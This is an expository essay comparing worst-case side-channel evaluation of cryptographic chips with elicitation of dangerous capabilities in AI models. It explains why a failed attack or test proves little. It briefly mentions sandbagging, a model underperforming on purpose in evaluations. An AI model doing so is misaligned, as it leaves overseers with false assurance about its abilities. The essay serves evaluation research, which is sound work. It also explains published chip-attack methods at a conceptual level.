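# Worst-case attack search in side-channel evaluation as a model for AI capability elicitation, and what a failed attempt shows

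## Side-channel attacks and capability elicitation: what each test looks for

A side-channel evaluation is a security test for chips that hold secret keys, such as the chip in a bank card. The tester measures the chip while it works, usually its power use or running time, and tries to work out the key from the measurements. In capability elicitation, a tester tries to get an AI model to perform a task, often a dangerous one, as well as it can.

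In both kinds of test, a successful attempt proves that the chip leaks or that the model has the ability. After a failed attempt, the tester can't tell from the result alone whether there was nothing to find or the attempt was too weak to find it. Kocher (2005), in *Design and Validation Strategies for Obtaining Assurance in Countermeasures to Power Analysis*, described this imbalance for chips, writing that insecurity "can be demonstrated conclusively", while evidence of security "is more open-ended".

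### How a chip gives away its key

A cryptographic key is a string of bits that controls what an encryption algorithm does. The algorithm is usually public, so secrecy depends on the key. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) specifies in its glossary entry *cryptographic key* that only someone who knows the key can reproduce or reverse the algorithm's operation. A common length is 128 bits, which allows about 3.4 × 10^38 keys, far too many to try one after another.

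A real chip exposes more to an attacker than the algorithm does on paper, where only the inputs and outputs are visible. NIST's entry *Side-Channel Attack* lists timing, power consumption, and electromagnetic and acoustic emissions. Each of these is a side channel, a physical by-product of computation that carries information about the secret.

Timing is the easiest case to follow. RSA and some other public-key systems raise a number to a secret power. A simple program for this works through the secret exponent bit by bit and does an extra multiplication only when the bit is 1, so the total running time depends on the secret. Kocher's *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* showed that many timings for different known inputs can reveal the whole exponent, not just how many ones it contains. The attacker guesses the next bit, calculates how long that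 step should have taken for each input, and subtracts the result from the measured totals. A right guess removes some of the real variation, so the remaining times scatter less, while a wrong guess adds variation unrelated to the actual computation, so they scatter more. In a trial on a 120-MHz Pentium computer, with 250 timings at a time, this comparison favoured the correct step over an incorrect one in about 88% of cases.

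Power use reveals data because most chips use CMOS transistors, which draw much of their current when bits change value. As Standaert explains in *Introduction to Side-Channel Attacks*, the highest peak comes when a bit goes from 0 to 1, so the current at a given instant depends on the data being processed. To record the current, the tester puts a small resistor in the supply line and samples the voltage across it. The recording of one operation is called a trace. In *Differential Power Analysis*, Kocher, Jaffe and Jun give the example of a one-millisecond operation sampled five million times a second, which yields a trace of 5,000 points.

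Sometimes a single trace is enough, because the chip runs visibly different instructions for a 0 and for a 1. More often the part that depends on the data is smaller than the noise, and the attacker needs statistics over many traces, a method called differential power analysis. Against DES, an older cipher with a 56-bit key, the attacker guesses six key bits at a time, so there are only 64 possibilities to test. The attacker uses each guess to predict the value of one bit inside the computation for every recorded encryption, sorts the traces into two groups by that predicted bit, and compares the averages. If the guess is right, the averages differ at the moments when the chip handles that bit; if it is wrong, the sorting is effectively random and the averages are nearly equal. Eight such searches give 48 bits of the key, and trying every combination of the last eight bits is trivial. The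 large number of possible keys no longer protects the cipher, because the attacker can check the key in pieces.

An attacker who wants to use more than one predicted bit needs a leakage model, which is a rule for how data affect power use. The simplest is the Hamming weight model, which ties power use to the number of ones in a value, so 10110000 counts as three and 00000001 as one. A variant counts the bits that flip when one value replaces another. Both models treat every bit alike, which is only roughly accurate for real chips. When the model fits, an attack can need few measurements. In Standaert's worked example against an unprotected DES implementation, the correct piece of the key stood out after about 100 encryptions. An attack that uses a poorly fitting model can fail even if the chip leaks a lot of information.

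Attackers get a better model by profiling a copy of the device whose key they can set. They record the copy while it handles known values, learn what each value looks like in the measurements, and then attack the device with the unknown key. In *Template Attacks*, Chari, Rao and Rohatgi typically took about a thousand recordings for each candidate operation and kept a description of both the average signal and the noise around it, called a template. Earlier methods had tried to average the noise away. One of their targets was a careful implementation of the RC4 cipher, where an attacker could expect to record the key set-up only once. One recording was enough with templates but too little for the existing methods, and Chari, Rao and Rohatgi knew of no earlier successful side-channel attack on a reasonable RC4 implementation. A tester who used only the older methods would have passed the same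 implementation.

The countermeasure that matters most for the later sections is masking, which splits each secret value into random shares. With two shares, the chip represents a secret 1 as either (0,1) or (1,0), and a secret 0 as either (0,0) or (1,1), choosing at random each time. Each share alone is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so an attacker has to measure both and combine them. In theory, the number of measurements an attacker needs grows exponentially with the number of shares. Standaert's *Towards Fair and Efficient Evaluations of Leaking Cryptographic Devices* adds that the leakage of each share must be noisy enough and independent of the others. Real circuits can break the independence condition, so a chip still has to be measured even if its design has a security proof. NIST's project page *Masked Circuits for Block-Ciphers* warns that glitches during a computation cause complications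 and that the resistance a masked chip reaches depends on the implementation.

The main attacks are the timing attack, which Kocher published in 1996, power analysis, which Kocher, Jaffe and Jun published in 1999, and template attacks, which Chari and colleagues published in 2002. Weak tests were already a problem by 1999. Kocher and colleagues had by then extracted keys from almost 50 products in their laboratory, and they reported that several vulnerable products had passed reviews that used naive data processing.

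### What an evaluation of an AI model looks for

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could do a particular harmful thing, such as breaking into a computer network. Testers can rarely try the harmful thing itself, so they build a stand-in, such as a practice network in place of a company's. They then get the model to do the stand-in task as well as it can, a step called elicitation, and use its score to infer an upper limit on what it would manage in real use. If the elicitation is weak, that limit will be too low.

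The tester wants to measure a model's ability, which is different from its inclination. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal shows what the model tends to do when asked in that way. It does not show what the model could do if a user found a wording that got past the refusal, or if someone with access to the model's weights, the numbers that training sets, trained the refusal away. Testers may therefore use a "helpful-only" version of the model, which the developer has trained to comply with any request. This does not completely separate ability from inclination, because the model may still have some aversion to harmful tasks and score low on a test of ability for that reason.

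Refusals aside, how well a language model does a task depends a good deal on how the tester sets it up. Prompting is the choice of instructions, such as telling the model to break the problem into steps. A scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists other methods, such as generating many answers and choosing the best, or having several copies of the model criticise one another. None of these methods changes the model's weights, yet the institute cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as using five to twenty times more computation in training.

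Longer attempts use more tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. The token budget is the amount of text the model may get through before the tester stops it. This budget affects what a failure means, because a model that would have finished with ten times the budget gets the same failing score as one that would never have finished.

Fine-tuning goes further than prompts and scaffolds because it changes the model's weights. The tester trains the model on examples of the task, or of something close to it, and then tests it again. This can bring out an ability that no prompt reached, but it can also teach the model something it could not do before, in which case the score partly reflects the added training. A tester can reduce that risk by making the training examples less like the test tasks, but then the training may fail to remove whatever was holding the model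 back on the test, which could be sandbagging (deliberate underperformance).

AISI calls elicitation part science and part craft, and says that current methods are often inconsistent and transfer poorly between models or tasks. Standaert similarly describes the first stage of a side-channel evaluation, taking and cleaning up the measurements, as essentially heuristic and highly dependent on engineering skill. An evaluator who overlooks the informative part of a trace cannot make up for it later with better statistics.

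### Three claims a failed attempt might support

Suppose the tester has tried and failed, and now has to write down a conclusion. There are at least three candidates, and they differ a great deal in strength:

- **This attempt failed.** The tester used certain methods on this chip or model and did not get the key, or the dangerous performance.
- **Attackers of a stated strength would fail.** Nobody with less than a given amount of skill, time, equipment and access would do better.
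- **Nothing is there.** The chip does not leak its key, or the model does not have the ability.

An honest record is enough to show that an attempt failed, but its value to others depends on who made the attempt. In a black-box chip test, the laboratory gets no design documents, and the product passes if the laboratory cannot extract the keys. Kocher reported in 2005 that the results of such tests were inconsistent because inexperienced laboratories miss flaws that better ones would find. Some vendors had chosen weaker laboratories because they were cheaper and passed more products.

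A failed attempt may also not show how close it came to succeeding. A side-channel attack often produces a list of candidate keys ranked by likelihood, which the tester then tries in order. Standaert considers a tester who stops after the first 2^40 candidates, about a trillion. The right key might be at position 2^45, which a patient attacker could reach with 32 times the work, or somewhere between 2^80 and 2^100, which would take at least a trillion times the work. The failed search looks the same in both cases, so the evaluator needs a separate method to estimate the key's position.

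To claim that attackers of a stated strength would fail, testers must argue that they were at least as capable as those attackers. Chip certification has a formal system for this. *A Systematic Appraisal of Side Channel Evaluation Strategies* (Azouaoui, Bellizia and colleagues) describes how it works under the Common Criteria, an international certification scheme. The scheme's vulnerability assessment has levels from 1 (resistance to basic attackers) to 5 (resistance to attackers with high attack potential). For smart cards, evaluators rate the difficulty of an attack by factors that include the time it took, the expertise and equipment it needed, and how much the attacker knew about the product.

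AI testing has a looser counterpart. AISI uses elicitation experiments to relate a model's abilities to different kinds of malicious actor, who vary in their skill with models, their knowledge of the subject and the computing power available to them. A hundred full-time specialists can plausibly stand in for a lone attacker, but not for everyone who will ever download a model, because those people will keep inventing better scaffolds and training methods after the test is over. The same difficulty arises with chips, where, according to Azouaoui and colleagues, what counts as a practical attacker is partly subjective and changes over time. A claim that a test covers a given kind of attacker should therefore include the date it was made.

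People usually want to conclude that nothing is there, which is the claim a failed attempt supports least. Azouaoui (2021) writes in the doctoral thesis *Shortcut Side-Channel Security Evaluations* that "unsuccessful attacks do not prove security". Showing that a chip leaks nothing at all is mostly impractical anyway. Kocher saw no reliable way to make sure that a smart card has no tiny leaks, and a leak of a thousandth of a bit per transaction can be enough for an attacker who combines many transactions. A more realistic aim is to set an upper bound on how much information leaks and design the system to tolerate that much. For an AI model, the claim would be that no prompt, scaffold or budget brings out the ability. Anyone who makes this claim also has to decide how much fine-tuning still counts as bringing an ability out, since with enough training the model may simply learn it.

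The danger is having evidence for one of these claims and believing another. Side-channel researchers call the result a false sense of security, which *How to Certify the Leakage of a Chip?* (Durvaux, Standaert and Veyrat-Charvillon, 2014) defines as "an insecure cryptographic implementation that would look secure in front of one particular adversary". In that situation, the attempt did fail, but a different adversary can still get the key.

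Durvaux and colleagues were mainly concerned with an evaluator whose leakage model is wrong, and who therefore extracts less information (the perceived information) than the measurements contain (the mutual information). The AI equivalent is a dangerous model that looks incapable to one tester, who may have used a poor prompt, set too small a token budget, or mistaken a refusal for an inability.

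## How a worst-case side-channel evaluation is carried out

Azouaoui and colleagues suggest a "backwards evaluation," in which the evaluator first plays the strongest attacker that anyone can specify, then gives up that attacker's advantages one at a time and records how much harder the attack becomes. They start with the strongest attacker because an evaluator who attacks a chip as an ordinary attacker would, and fails, learns little about stronger attackers.

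### Starting from the strongest attacker

Most of the worst-case attacker's advantages apply during profiling, when the evaluator is learning how the device leaks. At that stage the evaluator:

- has the source code, or a description of the circuit if the protection is in hardware;
- chooses the inputs and sets the keys;
- sees the random numbers that the device uses for masking;
- can switch countermeasures off, if the device allows it.

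The evaluator may put almost any amount of effort into profiling, because the aim is to make the attack as strong as possible. The evaluator then attacks fresh measurements without knowing the key or the random numbers used when they were produced.

In software, developers can fairly easily give an evaluator the program's random numbers, which someone who steals a bank card can't read from the card. They make the program output these numbers during the evaluation, which barely changes how the rest of the program leaks, and remove this access before release.

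If the worst-case attack works, the evaluator drops an assumption, such as access to the source code, and checks whether the attack is still feasible. The evaluator then reports how much more measurement or profiling the weaker attacker would need. If there is a good reason why the full attack is impossible on a particular device, the evaluator starts from slightly weaker assumptions.

The worst-case attacker is easier to define than the "best practical" one, because what counts as practical is partly subjective and changes over time. Common Criteria laboratories work from a confidential list of known attacks, but Azouaoui and colleagues see no scientific basis for what is on it, and the best attacker might combine methods in ways the list does not cover. Laboratories can agree much more easily on whether the evaluator had the source code, though they may still disagree about whether the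 evaluator made the best possible use of it.

*Worst-case side-channel security* (Bronchain, 2022) argues that a chip may stay in use for years while attacks improve, so a result based on the best attack known at its release goes out of date. In a worst-case evaluation, evaluators try to estimate the number of measurements below which no attack will succeed. Known attacks may at first need many more measurements than this, but Bronchain expects the gap to narrow over the product's life. Since a better measurement setup or leakage model could always lower the estimate, Bronchain often calls such evaluations "close to" worst-case.

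Bronchain used simulations to test the objection that an attacker who knows the random numbers during profiling is too unrealistic for the result to have any bearing on real attacks. The simulations covered masked devices with two and three shares, and compared methods that use the random numbers in profiling with methods that do not. When the masking worked as intended, both kinds eventually extracted all the information in the leakage. The methods without the random numbers needed more profiling measurements, and the difference grew with the noise and the number of shares. In these cases, knowing the random numbers only saved the evaluator time.

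The saving can be large. ASCAD is a public set of measurements from a chip running a two-share masked version of the AES cipher. Bronchain profiled it with 5,000 traces and known random numbers, then attacked with a single trace. In all 100 trials, the right key ranked so high among the candidates that finding it was trivial. The whole procedure took less than four minutes on a laptop.

### How far each step can be trusted

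Azouaoui and colleagues divide an evaluation into five steps: measurement, detection and mapping, modelling, information extraction, and information processing. For each step, they ask whether an evaluator can argue that no better method exists.

There is no theoretical way to design the best measurement setup, and there probably never will be. A poor setup adds noise, and masking amplifies the effect of noise exponentially, so a laboratory with a poor setup can greatly overestimate the security of a masked chip. Laboratories can reduce this risk by publishing their setups and comparing them on a common measure, such as the signal-to-noise ratio (the variation caused by the data divided by the variation caused by noise). Azouaoui and colleagues consider the remaining risk moderate.

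In detection, the evaluator looks for any point in the traces that depends on the data. In mapping, the evaluator connects those points to particular operations in the program or circuit. Detection usually uses a statistical test, which can never prove that there is no leak. The test has a miss rate, the probability that it misses a leak that exists. The evaluator can lower this rate by taking more traces or cleaner ones.

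How much a missed leak matters depends on what the evaluator does next. If attacks follow, one confirmed leak is enough to reject the claim that the device is secure, and the leaks the test missed do little harm. If the evaluation stops at detection, as the American standard FIPS 140-3 permits for some ciphers, any missed leak may let an insecure device pass. A worst-case evaluator knows every value inside the device, so they expect to find leaks and can locate them with simple tools. For an evaluator who doesn't know the random numbers used in a masked device, finding the relevant points may be a hard problem with no known best solution.

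Azouaoui and colleagues worry most about modelling. To model the leakage, the evaluator estimates how likely each measurement is for every value the chip might be handling. On an unprotected chip, evaluators commonly use one template for each value. With masking, the secret affects only how the leakages of several shares vary together. An evaluator who can't compute the shares has to find which points of the trace to combine. A trace of 5,000 points contains about 12.5 million pairs and about 21 billion triples, so trying every combination soon becomes impractical as the number of shares grows.

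An evaluator who knows the random numbers avoids much of this difficulty. They can compute every share and learn separately how each one leaks, using well-understood statistics. Someone without the random numbers sees a mixture of many distributions for each secret value and has to separate them. Strong access therefore makes more difference in modelling than in any other part of the evaluation.

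Even a worst-case evaluator can get the model wrong. Treating the shares separately is sound only if they leak independently. When Bronchain simulated masking that broke this condition, a method that assumed independence extracted less information than the leakage contained. A neural network that did not assume independence extracted all of it, but needed more profiling data. An evaluator who treats the shares separately should therefore also check that they leak independently.

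Information extraction carries little risk once the evaluator has a good model. The evaluator feeds it fresh measurements, and it gives a probability for each possible value. Azouaoui and colleagues expect no loss at this step and consider it easy to automate.

The last step, information processing, combines these probabilities into a guess at the whole key. If the attack recovers the key in pieces, the evidence can be combined optimally, and for ciphers such as AES, algorithms can closely estimate the right key's rank among the candidates. More advanced attacks use the mathematical relations between many values inside the computation to try to solve for the whole key at once. These attacks need more computing power, and their success depends on settings that evaluators choose by trial and judgment. Azouaoui and colleagues recommend trying both kinds of attack, because the difference between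 the results indicates how much depends on those choices. In published evaluations so far, the loss from imperfect choices has usually been small.

Standaert was more optimistic about modelling in 2016, when only measurement seemed inherently heuristic and the other steps seemed close enough to optimal. By 2020, Standaert had co-authored the appraisal that found the main risk in modelling. The earlier overview had already warned that better-protected chips would need statistics over many points at once, and modelling is hardest on those chips.

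### Why an evaluator can't skip profiling

Profiling is expensive, and a real attacker may not have a copy of the device to practise on. It would be convenient if some attack worked on every chip without any prior knowledge of how the chip leaks. Researchers call such an attack generic, and they had proposed several candidates by the time Whitnall, Oswald and Standaert, in *The myth of generic DPA... and the magic of learning* (2014), proved that none can work in all cases. (DPA is differential power analysis.)

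The proof depends on how little a generic attack may assume. For each guess at part of the key, the attacker can predict a value inside the cipher for every input. An ordinary attack also uses a leakage model, such as the Hamming weight model. A generic attack can use only whether two predicted values are equal, so it can only sort the measurements into groups with the same predicted value.

Suppose the attacker predicts the output of the AES S-box, a table that replaces each byte with another. The table is one-to-one, so whichever key the attacker guesses, each of the 256 possible input bytes has its own output and forms a group by itself. Because the grouping is the same for every guess, the attacker cannot use it to distinguish the right key from the wrong ones, however many measurements they take. The S-boxes of DES turn six bits into four, so four inputs share each output. Which four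 inputs share an output depends on the key, so a generic attack can use the groupings to compare key guesses.

Whitnall and colleagues conclude that evaluators need profiled attacks because some devices can't be tested soundly any other way. An evaluator who tries only generic attacks and fails can't tell, even with more measurements, whether the device is secure or the attacks could never have worked on it.

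Whitnall and colleagues added a small assumption, that power use is a simpler function of the data than the S-box is, which is true of many ordinary chips. The attacker fits a formula for power use under each key guess and prefers the guess that gives a simple formula. In simulations this worked against AES even when the leakage was quite complicated, but it failed when the leakage was as complicated as the S-box itself. It also needed more measurements than the best attack on a single bit.

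*Generic DPA Attacks* (Reparaz, Gierlichs and Verbauwhede, 2014) is less pessimistic about attacks without profiling. It shows that when each input gives a different predicted value, an attacker can ignore part of that value so that different inputs fall into the same group. The attacker can also target another value in the AES computation that is not one-to-one with the input. The lack of assumptions then becomes an advantage, because the attack works whatever form the leakage takes. It can even recover keys from a device that uses a constant key to encrypt data as they move across the chip.

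Reparaz and colleagues report in their conference slides that one workaround, ignoring part of the prediction, failed when the leakage was highly nonlinear, but another, attacking a later value, still worked. They concluded that generic attacks can help or hinder, depending on the situation.

This is consistent with the proof that no generic attack succeeds against every target, but attackers without a practice device are stronger than one might conclude from that proof. A manufacturer can't safely dismiss a successful profiled attack by arguing that real attackers would have no copy to profile. An evaluator who tries one generic attack on one value and fails may have chosen the wrong value.

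### The French agency's protected AES

France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, published a protected version of AES in 2019, along with its source code and a first assessment of its leakage. Experts wrote the software to encourage research, and did not offer it as a commercial product or as ready for certification. The assessment found no data-dependent leakage in up to 100,000 measurements. Bronchain and Standaert then recovered the full key with fewer than 2,000 measurements (*Side-Channel Countermeasures’ Dissection and the Limits of Closed Source Security Evaluations*, 2020).

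The software combines two protections, masking and shuffling. The masking uses two random numbers, *m* and *a*, so that the chip handles (*m* × *x*) ⊕ *a* instead of the secret byte *x*. Here × is a special multiplication whose result is always a byte, and ⊕ flips the bits of one number wherever the other has a one. All 16 bytes of an encryption share the same *m*, but each has its own *a*. With shuffling, the chip processes parts of the data in a random order, so an attacker doesn't know which part a given moment in the trace belongs to.

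The difficulties multiply for an attacker who has to deal with all of these protections at once, so Bronchain and Standaert attacked them separately, a method they call dissection. They knew from the source code where the program handled each random number, and because they also knew the random numbers during profiling, they could learn how each one leaked. They then attacked traces with unknown random numbers. They first recovered *m* from each trace by itself, correctly in all 200,000, and they recovered the random order of one operation with 98% accuracy. That left only *a*, which amounts to ordinary masking with two shares.

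Separating the protections also greatly reduced the work of profiling. For the operation that Bronchain and Standaert mainly used, a full model would need about 267 million templates, one for every combination of *m*, *a*, the masked byte and the possible positions in the order. If the parts leak independently, about 2,300 templates are enough.

Bronchain later compared five versions of the attack. The middle column below is for an attacker who can try about four billion candidate keys (2^32) after the measurements, which takes a modest amount of computing.

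| Version of the attack | Traces, with a search of candidate keys | Traces, without a search |
|---|---|---|
| Uses one operation that the software does not shuffle | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| Uses only shuffled operations, and ignores what the traces reveal about the order | 20,000 | more than 50,000 |
| Uses the same operations, and what the traces reveal about the order | 1,100 | 3,000 |
| As above, but considers only the most likely order | 1,200 | 4,000 |
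| Uses neural networks to model each share | 900 | 2,000 |

All five versions had the same inside knowledge and the same measurements, yet the weakest needed more than 20 times as many traces as the strongest. Most of that difference depends on whether the attack uses the information about the order. With four possible positions, an attacker who ignores the order faces roughly four times as much noise on each share. With two shares, the number of traces therefore rises by a factor of about 4 × 4 = 16, which is close to the increase from 1,100 to 20,000. Full access therefore does not guarantee a strong attack, and a worst-case evaluator who overlooked the order would have reported the device as much more secure than it is.

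The original assessment had a narrower aim and used basic attacks on one value at a time, while Bronchain and Standaert combined many values and used many points of the trace for each. Azouaoui and colleagues put the gap at a factor of more than 50, since the original assessment got no result from 100,000 measurements and the later attack succeeded with 2,000. The two teams used different boards, so part of the gap might have come from the equipment. ANSSI then shared its own measurements, and the attack recovered the key from about 5,000 of them, again with a search of 2^32 candidates. The gap on the same data was still at least a factor of 20.

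#### What machine learning missed

An alternative is to have a neural network find the pattern in the measurements. Bronchain tried this with the same informative points of the traces as the successful attacks, but without giving the network the random numbers or any information about how the masking worked. None of these attempts succeeded.

To find out why, Bronchain ran simulations with low noise. Against ordinary two-share masking, the network did as well as an attacker who knew the random numbers during profiling. It did much worse against the ANSSI type of masking, even when *m* leaked separately and only *a* remained to protect the secret. A person who knows the formula can easily undo the multiplication by *m*, but the network had to learn that multiplication from noisy examples. It needed about five times as many traces as for ordinary masking when the values were 4-bit, and even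 a hundred times as many were not enough when they were 8-bit, the size that AES uses. Bronchain acknowledges that these experiments don't show what a better network or more profiling might achieve.

The ANSSI case qualifies the earlier finding that knowing the random numbers only saves time. That finding came from simpler masking, where a network could learn the whole relation from the data. In the ANSSI case, an evaluator who doesn't know the random numbers may need so much extra profiling that they exhaust a fixed budget before finding the leak, and report that nothing leaks.

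The best of the five attacks used neural networks, so machine learning itself was not the weak part. But in that attack, Bronchain had already separated the protections, and each network only had to model one share.

Masure and Strullu (2021) released ASCADv2, a public dataset of measurements, with *Side Channel Analysis against the ANSSI’s protected AES implementation on ARM* so that researchers could compare attacks fairly. When Wu, Perin and Picek began working on ASCADv2, researchers could already break several other protected targets with a single measurement, but nobody had broken ASCADv2 without prior knowledge of the random shares. In *Don’t Learn What You already Know*, Masure, Cristiani and colleagues propose building the masking scheme into the model so that it does not have to learn the scheme from measurements.

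#### Why the authors do not blame the design

Bronchain and Standaert write that their findings are "not due to design flaws". Most of the attacks in the table assume that the shares leak independently, so they couldn't have exploited dependent leakage. They succeeded because masking also needs enough noise, and the chip, an ordinary low-cost processor, had too little for two shares to protect it. Bronchain and Standaert estimated from the noise they measured that the same type of masking would need 18 shares to withstand 2^64 measurements.

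ANSSI had already noted the low noise in its report. Bronchain mentions one operation that the designers could easily have shuffled and did not, but four of the five attacks did not use it.

### A case where inside knowledge matters less

Azouaoui and colleagues compare the ANSSI case with an attack on elliptic-curve cryptography, a kind of public-key system. The secret is a large number by which the device multiplies a point on an elliptic curve. Their example program always takes the same time to run, which defeats a timing attack, but it has no masking.

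For each bit of the secret number, the device carries out a long, predictable series of calculations. The evaluator guesses the bit, predicts the values that should appear in those calculations, and checks them against the trace. Each value leaks very little information, with an average signal-to-noise ratio of about 0.018, compared with about 0.1 for typical operations in the ANSSI case. But the attack can use 1,600 values for each bit from a single trace, and about 1,000 are enough to identify the bit with high confidence.

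An attack without the source code is weaker but still dangerous. There are only a few natural ways to program the underlying arithmetic, and an attacker can try them in turn or consult public examples. Azouaoui and colleagues estimate that an attacker who works out only the multiplication method can use about 46% of the key-dependent leakage. Working out how the program reduces large results to a fixed size adds more than 50 percentage points, and working out the addition method adds about 3.

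In the ANSSI case, by contrast, taking away the source code and the random numbers makes the attack substantially harder. Without the code, an attacker probably can't target the masking and the shuffling separately, and without the random numbers, profiling takes much more work. An attacker with neither also has to search for the right combinations of points. Azouaoui and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the elliptic-curve program's lack of protection, which leaves many targets that simple tools can find. Two examples are too few for a general rule about which devices depend on secrecy, so an evaluator has to test the effect of each advantage on the device in question.

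### Open and closed evaluation

In an open evaluation, the evaluator has full knowledge and control of the device, while in a closed one the manufacturer restricts both. Bronchain and Standaert favour the open approach, partly because of Kerckhoffs's principle that a cryptographic system should remain secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Cipher designers have long followed this principle, but some certification practices still encourage closed evaluation of chips.

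Bronchain concludes from the ANSSI case that publishing the code was not a mistake, even though it made the attack possible. The chip would have leaked just as much if the code had been kept secret, but evaluators would have found the leak harder to detect and might have overstated the chip's security.

Secrecy about how a device works delays an attacker, but Bronchain objects that the delay lasts only as long as it takes to reverse-engineer one implementation. Standaert notes that in masked software, the places in a trace where the shares leak act as a kind of second secret. But they stay the same for as long as the product is in use, and a single leak of the source code could remove the protection they give. Bronchain and Standaert mention published attacks on real products, including a Tesla key fob, in which the reverse engineering took a huge effort but the attack afterwards was straightforward.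 They say these products are not representative of certified ones.

The effort required is a better argument against relying on expert evaluation alone. *Generalized Power Attacks against Crypto Hardware using Long-Range Deep Learning* (2023) notes that adapting profiling methods to each new target takes considerable expertise and effort, and recommends low-effort automated attacks that design teams can run while still developing a chip. If an automated attack succeeds, the team finds a leak early and with little effort. If it fails, someone who knows the design still needs to try, because the neural networks given no information about ANSSI's masking also failed, on a device whose key could be recovered from fewer than 2,000 measurements.

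## Measuring how close an attack comes to the best possible one

The neural networks that failed against ANSSI's protected AES look like weak attacks only because Bronchain and Standaert had recovered the key another way. Someone evaluating a new chip usually has no earlier successful attack to compare with. To judge a failed attack, they need to know how much information the chip leaks and how much of it the attack used.

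*A Unified Framework for the Analysis of Side-Channel Key Recovery Attacks* (Standaert, Malkin and Yung, 2009) proposed that evaluators measure the quality of the chip separately from the skill of the attacker. Researchers at the time typically reported that one implementation resisted a certain attack better than another did, which mixes the two. Under the proposal, an information measure describes the chip alone. It is the average amount by which a measurement reduces uncertainty about the key. Other measures describe the attacker. The success rate is the probability that the right key is among the attacker's first few guesses after a given number of measurements, and the guessing entropy is the average number of keys the attacker would have to try.

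A chip that leaks more information is usually easier to attack, but there are exceptions. Standaert and colleagues give an example with a 4-bit key and no noise. On one chip, the 16 possible internal values produce four power levels, with four values at each level. A measurement narrows 16 candidates to four, so it gives 2 bits of information, and the attacker's first guess is right one time in four. On another chip, nine of the values share one power level and the other seven are spread over four more levels. This chip leaks less on average, about 1.84 bits, yet a first guess after one measurement is right five times in 16. The first chip becomes easier to attack only when the attacker has more than two measurements.

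Adding noise to the same example reversed the order of the two chips, which then leaked about 0.58 and 0.78 bits. A comparison between chips therefore applies only at the noise level tested. Standaert and colleagues proved a firm link between information and success for some simple kinds of noisy leakage and showed that it does not hold in general. They recommend reporting both measures, and they expect information to be the better guide when an attack needs many measurements, as attacks on well-protected chips do.

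### Mutual information and perceived information

The information measure that evaluators now use is mutual information (MI). Call the secret value *Y* and the measurement *L*, and write p for the true probabilities with which the chip produces each combination of the two. Then

MI(*Y*; *L*) = H(*Y*) + Σ p(*y*, *l*) log₂ p(*y* | *l*)

where the sum runs over every secret value *y* and every measurement *l*. H(*Y*) is the uncertainty before the measurement, which is 8 bits for a random byte. The sum is zero or negative, and its size is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards.

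De Chérisey, Guilley and colleagues used mutual information to derive a lower bound on the number of measurements an attacker needs to reach a given success rate, whatever their method or knowledge. In rough terms, if each measurement gives at most 0.01 bits about a key byte, an attacker needs at least 800 measurements to be certain of all 8 bits.

Nobody knows p for a real chip, however. The evaluator has a model m, estimated from profiling traces, which assigns a probability m(*y* | *l*) to each secret value after each measurement. Perceived information (PI) is what the evaluator extracts with that model:

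PI(*Y*; *L*; m) = H(*Y*) + Σ p(*y*, *l*) log₂ m(*y* | *l*)

The first p stays in the formula because the measurements still come from the real chip. Only their interpretation comes from the model. Subtracting one formula from the other cancels H(*Y*) and leaves

MI − PI = Σ p(*l*) × D(*l*), with D(*l*) = Σ p(*y* | *l*) log₂ [p(*y* | *l*) / m(*y* | *l*)]

D(*l*) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the model's, after measurement *l*. The difference between MI and PI is the average of D(*l*) over all measurements. Masure, Cassiers and colleagues (2023), in *Information Bounds and Convergence Rates for Side-Channel Security Evaluators*, call this difference the attacker's regret.

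The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the model's probabilities are exactly right. The logarithm in the PI formula works like a score for a weather forecaster, who scores higher for having given a higher probability to what happened. On average, no forecaster can score higher than one who gives the true probabilities. PI can therefore understate a leak but never overstate it, although an estimate of PI from a limited number of test traces may be too high by chance.

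A PI of 0.05 bits means that the chip leaks at least 0.05 bits per measurement, but a PI of zero is no evidence that the chip is secure, because the model may fail to capture any of the leakage.

### Two shares, observed one at a time

A small example shows how large the gap can be. A chip masks a secret bit with two random shares, which are equal if the secret is 0 and different if it is 1. An attacker can read each share, but each reading has a 10% chance of being wrong.

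One reading alone is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the secret is, so it gives 0 bits of information about the secret. An attacker with both readings guesses 0 if they agree and 1 if they differ. Two wrong readings cancel out, so the guess is wrong only when exactly one reading is wrong, which has a probability of 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. The two readings together therefore give 1 − h(0.18) bits, where h is the binary entropy, the uncertainty about a yes-or-no event with the given probability:

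h(*x*) = −*x* log₂ *x* − (1 − *x*) log₂(1 − *x*)

Since h(0.18) is about 0.68, the pair leaks about 0.32 bits.

An evaluator who looks at one reading at a time will give each value of the secret a probability of one half, whatever the reading. Their PI will be 0 and the chip will look perfectly secure, even if they take a million more readings in the same way. But an attacker who combines the readings and takes a majority vote over nine encryptions, each with fresh shares, gets the bit right almost 99% of the time.

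PI can be negative if the model is bad enough, as Standaert (2021) points out in *Evaluating and Designing Against Side-Channel Leakage*. Suppose an evaluator combines the two readings correctly but believes that each is wrong only 1% of the time. The model is far too confident, and its PI is about −0.04 bits. The attack would still work, because the model always ranks the more likely bit first. A negative PI shows that the model's probabilities are wrong, which is a reason to improve the model before drawing any conclusion about the chip.

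### Leakage certification

An evaluator can't calculate MI − PI directly, because that would require the true distribution. In 2014, Durvaux and colleagues proposed an indirect check called leakage certification. It separates two kinds of model error. Estimation error comes from having too few profiling traces and shrinks as the evaluator collects more. Assumption error comes from choosing a type of model that can't match the chip's leakage, and no number of traces will remove it.

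They checked for estimation error with cross-validation. They split their traces into ten parts, built the model from nine and computed the PI on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had been the test set once. The model is always tested on traces that were not used to build it, so memorising noise does not raise the PI. The average of the ten results is the estimate of PI, and their spread indicates how precise it is.

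Durvaux and colleagues tried this on a small microcontroller running AES, with 1,000 traces for each of the 256 values of one byte. They compared templates with a simpler model that predicts power use from the individual input and output bits of the S-box. The simpler model had fewer quantities to estimate, so its ten results converged sooner, but to a lower PI. Close agreement in cross-validation therefore shows only that the evaluator has measured the model's PI precisely, and the model may still be poor.

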